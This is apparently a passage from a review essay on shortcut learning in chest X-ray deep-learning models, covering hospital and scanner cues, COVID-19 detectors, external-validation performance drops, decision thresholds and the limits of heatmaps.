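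The heatmaps show only a few chosen images, and Zech et al. call heatmaps inexact. NIH's data also don't record which scans were portable, so Zech et al. could not measure how closely portable scanning was associated with pneumonia there. Mount Sinai's data give some idea of how well it predicts pneumonia. The published figures imply that about 40% of Mount Sinai's portable scans with a recorded department had the pneumonia label, against roughly 17% of all its other images. Ranking images only by which of these two groups they belong to would give an AUC of about 0.60.

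Zech et al. expect the cue from portable scanners to carry over to new hospitals. But it would be of little use to a doctor, who already knows the patient is in bed and ordered the X-ray to check the lungs.

Chest tubes are a more dangerous case. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around the lung, by draining the air through a tube. Many NIH images labelled with pneumothorax show such a tube, and a network may learn to detect the tube because it is easier to see than the leak. Zech and colleagues point out that in an emergency department this network might clear untreated patients, who need the diagnosis, because they have no tube yet.

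Some evidence suggests that the portable cue carries over less well than Zech supposed. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia network trained to ignore the direction in which the X-rays passed through the chest, which is usually front to back in bedside scans. It did better than a standard network on data from outside hospitals. Direction and portability are not quite the same, but if the cue had been equally reliable everywhere, removing it should not have helped.

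Detecting a cue that carries over to other hospitals requires a different test, which compares patients with and without the disease who are alike in everything else on record. Several of the same researchers ran this test on a hip fracture model in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019). The model had an AUC of 0.78 on ordinary test images. Matching patients on age and sex lowered it to 0.76, and also matching on other patient details, such as weight and recent falls, lowered it to 0.67. Adding hospital details, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, lowered it to 0.52, no better than guessing.

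They then repeated the procedure on another group's hip fracture model, with fewer details available for matching. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching.

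## What later studies confirmed and corrected

### How the study became a standard example

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) helped make the pneumonia study a standard example of a shortcut. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on the usual tests but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. It illustrates the idea with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the researchers changed the positions.

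A rule based on shape or position would have passed the first test. So would one that counted white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Testing on pictures like the training ones can't distinguish between these rules, which is why Zech and colleagues needed images from other hospitals.

Geirhos and colleagues summarize the pneumonia study loosely. They write that the model "had unexpectedly learned to identify particular hospital systems with near-perfect accuracy", for example from a metal token on the image. They say it predicted pneumonia reasonably well by combining this information with each hospital's pneumonia rate, "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

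The near-perfect accuracy in identifying hospitals came from a separate network that Zech and colleagues trained only for that task. The artificial cohorts gave good evidence that the pneumonia networks also used the hospital in their predictions, but didn't measure how accurately those networks recognised it. The metal token was only one of several clues to the hospital.

The claim about pneumonia overstates the results. The pooled model ranked images well above chance at Indiana, and also within Mount Sinai and within NIH, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. The claim would better describe the baseline that ranks images by hospital alone. The pooled model seems to have learned roughly as much about pneumonia as the single-hospital networks did, while also learning to recognize the hospital.

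It is uncertain how much that amounts to. Scores within one hospital can also come from local cues such as portable scanners, so Geirhos and colleagues may be closer to the truth than the AUCs suggest, though the study doesn't establish this.

### The COVID-19 detectors

A shortcut, as defined above, should fail once the test data are different enough. Work on COVID-19 soon suggested that this might not always happen.

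In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many had trained them on positive images from one source and negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built models the same way to find out what such networks learn. Their positives were 408 images from a public repository, collected from journal figures and websites, and their negatives were the same 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. In such a dataset the source determines the label, so ranking images by source alone would give an AUC of 1.

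The main network, again a DenseNet-121, did very well on held-out images but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer for training because the positives and negatives came from the same region. But networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on held-out images from their own dataset and poorly on the other dataset.

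Zech and colleagues could not say how much of the drop in their models' performance came from differences in labelling. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether one such difference explained the performance gap in their own study. Images chosen for journals probably show clear disease, whereas the Spanish positives were based on laboratory tests, so some of those X-rays may have looked normal. When the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap remained. It also remained when they used simpler models.

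They then altered the images. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture raised the odds. These edits are a more direct test than anything in the pneumonia study, because they change the suspected cue in a disease model's input while the patient and the lungs stay the same.

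Some cues worked in both datasets. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in either one, and the link between positioning and the COVID-19 label also carried over. A model that relies on such cues can pass an external test, so DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing alone may not be enough. They also conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. That estimate is less certain, because it attributes the whole drop in performance at new hospitals to shortcuts. Different equipment can make real disease look different from the training images, and their checks did not exclude this as a cause.

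How researchers assemble a dataset seems to matter a great deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that check whether a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast, separates positive images from negative ones. Sharpness and contrast each did so in COVIDx, an early open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals, although those could still contain other shortcuts.

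### How often models do worse elsewhere

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms from 83 studies. Over 80% did worse on external data and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) gives the cut-off for a substantial drop as 0.10 in AUC.

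Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2019, of which 77 allowed a direct comparison between internal and external results. Performance was 6% lower on external data on average, and individual results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The loss exceeded 10% in 17 of the 77 studies (22%), close to the quarter that Yu and colleagues found, although the two reviews measured performance differently.

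The drops in the pneumonia study seem ordinary compared with these. The single-hospital networks lost between 0.025 and 0.085 in AUC. Only the pooled model's drop of 0.116 would count as substantial, and it came largely from an inflated internal score. A large drop can reflect either an inflated internal score or a poor external one, and a review that counts drops doesn't separate the two. Some of the algorithms with large drops may therefore work as well at new hospitals as their competitors.

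The reviews may also understate the problem. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because such a high share of the published models performed well both internally and externally. If researchers left disappointing external tests unpublished, the typical loss is larger than 6%.

Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a radiology CNN on outside data. However, Kelly and colleagues' review counted 25 deep-learning studies from 2015 to 2017 that had tested their models at outside institutions, though the count covers tasks such as outlining organs as well as diagnosis. Another 84 studies did so in 2018 and 2019, but the field grew just as fast, so the share of studies with such a test stayed at about one in five.

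Suleman and colleagues reviewed evidence from 2022 to 2025 and found a median drop in AUC of only about 0.03. Their review can't show that models have improved, because it rests on six studies of CT and MRI scans, and its main table mislabels a study of nasopharynx scans as one of prostate cancer. In one of the six studies, a neck fracture detector kept its sensitivity when tested on a group of older trauma patients (85% before, 86% in this group), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%.

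### Two recent tests at Stanford

Rafferty and Rajan and others trained classifiers to identify where an X-ray came from, and the results leave little doubt that X-rays carry traces of their origin. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also measured how far their 18 models agreed on which X-rays most resemble one another. The source collection by itself explained 48% of the variation in agreement from image to image, while 14 medical findings together explained 10%. This fits Zech and colleagues' earlier observation that the hospital accounted for more of the variation in image features than pneumonia did.

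It is much less clear how much these traces lower a network's performance at a new hospital. Two groups trained networks on NIH images, tested them on images from Stanford's CheXpert collection, and got very different results. The AUCs in the table are averages over several findings, so they are weak evidence about pneumonia in particular.

| | Rafferty and Rajan | Chapagai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
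| NIH training images | About 25,000, back-to-front views only | 76,491, all frontal views |
| Stanford labels | A program that reads radiology reports | Consensus of three or five radiologists |
| Findings averaged | Six, including "no finding" | Eight |
| AUC at NIH | 0.869–0.921 (seven networks) | 0.857 (one CNN) |
| AUC at Stanford | 0.484–0.538 | 0.824 |

Rafferty and Rajan's networks did little better than guessing at Stanford, while the performance of Chapagai and colleagues' CNN fell by only 0.033. The two groups measured different things, so averaging their results would be meaningless.

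Wrong labels may explain part of the low AUC, but random errors would not lower it enough. When Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 of the Stanford labels, each agreed with only about half. For pneumonia, one agreed with 35% and the other with 15%. Wrong labels move any AUC towards 0.5, but if half of the positive labels were wrong at random and all the negative ones were right, an AUC of 0.82 would fall only to about 0.66. Networks that Rafferty and Rajan trained at Stanford also reached AUCs of up to 0.848 on the same kind of labels.

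Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues fitted simple classifiers to images from a Boston hospital and tested them elsewhere, using each collection's own labels. Performance fell by an average of 0.077 at Stanford. Rafferty and Rajan's networks, trained on images from the same Boston hospital, fell much further, from 0.760–0.893 there to 0.498–0.582 at Stanford. Two of the 18 models underlying the simple classifiers had Stanford images in their training data, but that is unlikely to account for so large a difference.

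The sampling and training may therefore matter more than the labels. Rafferty and Rajan removed some images of the more common classes before dividing their data, so their test sets no longer had the natural mix of patients. Their results also varied greatly between similar networks. When trained on Stanford images and tested on Spanish ones, a 50-layer network scored 0.590 and a 101-layer version of the same design scored 0.880. Both networks used the same images and labels, so differences between the hospitals alone can't explain the gap. Rafferty and Rajan used only one random seed, so we don't know how much the scores would change if they repeated the training.

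Chapagai and colleagues probably give the better estimate of how well a carefully trained NIH model can rank Stanford images. But their test used only 720 images, and only 19 of those showed pneumonia.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

Despite the smaller drop in AUC, the model was not ready to use at Stanford with the decision thresholds that Chapagai and colleagues had chosen on NIH images. Sensitivity for edema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 0.424 at NIH to 0.008 at Stanford, where the CNN flagged one of 121 cases. It still ranked the images well for edema, with an AUC of 0.83. Sensitivity for an enlarged heart fell from 0.409 to 0.136.

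Zech and colleagues refitted the threshold at each hospital, so their study could not reveal this kind of drop in sensitivity. A change in prevalence alone would not have lowered the sensitivity, so the CNN must have given edema cases lower scores at Stanford than at NIH. The cause could have been differences in the equipment, the patients or what the radiologists counted as edema.

A fixed threshold can also make a model flag too many images. One of Rafferty and Rajan's NIH-trained networks had an average sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity of 0.001 on the Boston images, so it flagged almost every image. A hospital could not have predicted from the NIH results whether its new model would flag nearly every patient or nearly none.

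Rafferty and Rajan kept their thresholds fixed because they think hospitals can rarely adjust them in practice. Chapagai and colleagues conclude that hospitals must adjust them on a local sample before use. If both are right, many hospitals can't make the adjustments needed to use the models safely.

### External tests or repeated local ones

Results like these have led some researchers to question whether external testing can show that a model will work at hospitals in general. In a 2023 comment in *Nature Medicine*, Youssef and colleagues argued that recurring local validation should replace external validation of AI models in health care. Each hospital would test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test afterwards.

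Later studies also found that performance varied between hospitals, which supports Zech et al. Chapagai and colleagues' CNN had a slightly lower average AUC at Stanford than at NIH and a higher one in Hanoi. The AUC of Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' Boston classifiers fell by 0.151 on children's X-rays from Vietnam and by 0.040 at NIH, but did not change significantly on images from Spain or on adult X-rays from Hanoi. Good performance at one outside hospital is therefore weak evidence of good performance at another. A test result can also become outdated, since a hospital may replace its scanners or start to treat different patients.

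But a hospital's first local test of a model trained elsewhere is an external test. The disagreement is about whether tests at a few outside hospitals can replace tests at all the others. They can't replace local tests for setting thresholds, as the edema result shows, but they can screen out bad models early. The pooled pneumonia model's AUC of 0.931 would have misled buyers everywhere. One test at Indiana exposed the fault, which every hospital would otherwise have had to discover separately.

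Local testing also takes many labeled X-rays when a disease is rare. The NIH test set contained about 260 pneumonia images among 22,062, and the NIH network's AUC on it still had a margin of error of nearly 0.03 either way. To measure performance that precisely, a hospital with the same prevalence would need about as many X-rays, with better labels than NIH's, and a new set each time it repeated the test. Deliberately including extra pneumonia cases would reduce the number needed, but someone would still have to find and check them.

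Neither kind of test reliably exposes a model's reliance on a cue that predicts pneumonia at the hospital doing the testing, such as signs that an X-ray was taken with a portable scanner. A model that relies on such a cue can pass that hospital's test every year. Retraining the model on local images makes the cue even harder to detect, because the local test then becomes an internal one, with training and test images from the same hospital.

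Because of this problem, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require explanations of how a model reaches its predictions, such as heatmaps, before using it. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can identify individual mistakes. They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest and added that measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. The addition never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011. Heatmaps for wrong flags were usually as anatomically plausible as those for correct flags, and for the CNN the relation between plausibility and correctness reversed between NIH and Hanoi.

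The two findings are compatible. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to find suspicious features across a whole dataset, then altered those features to see whether the predictions changed. A doctor looking at one patient's heatmap can't do that, and a bright patch over the lungs is poor evidence that the model is right.
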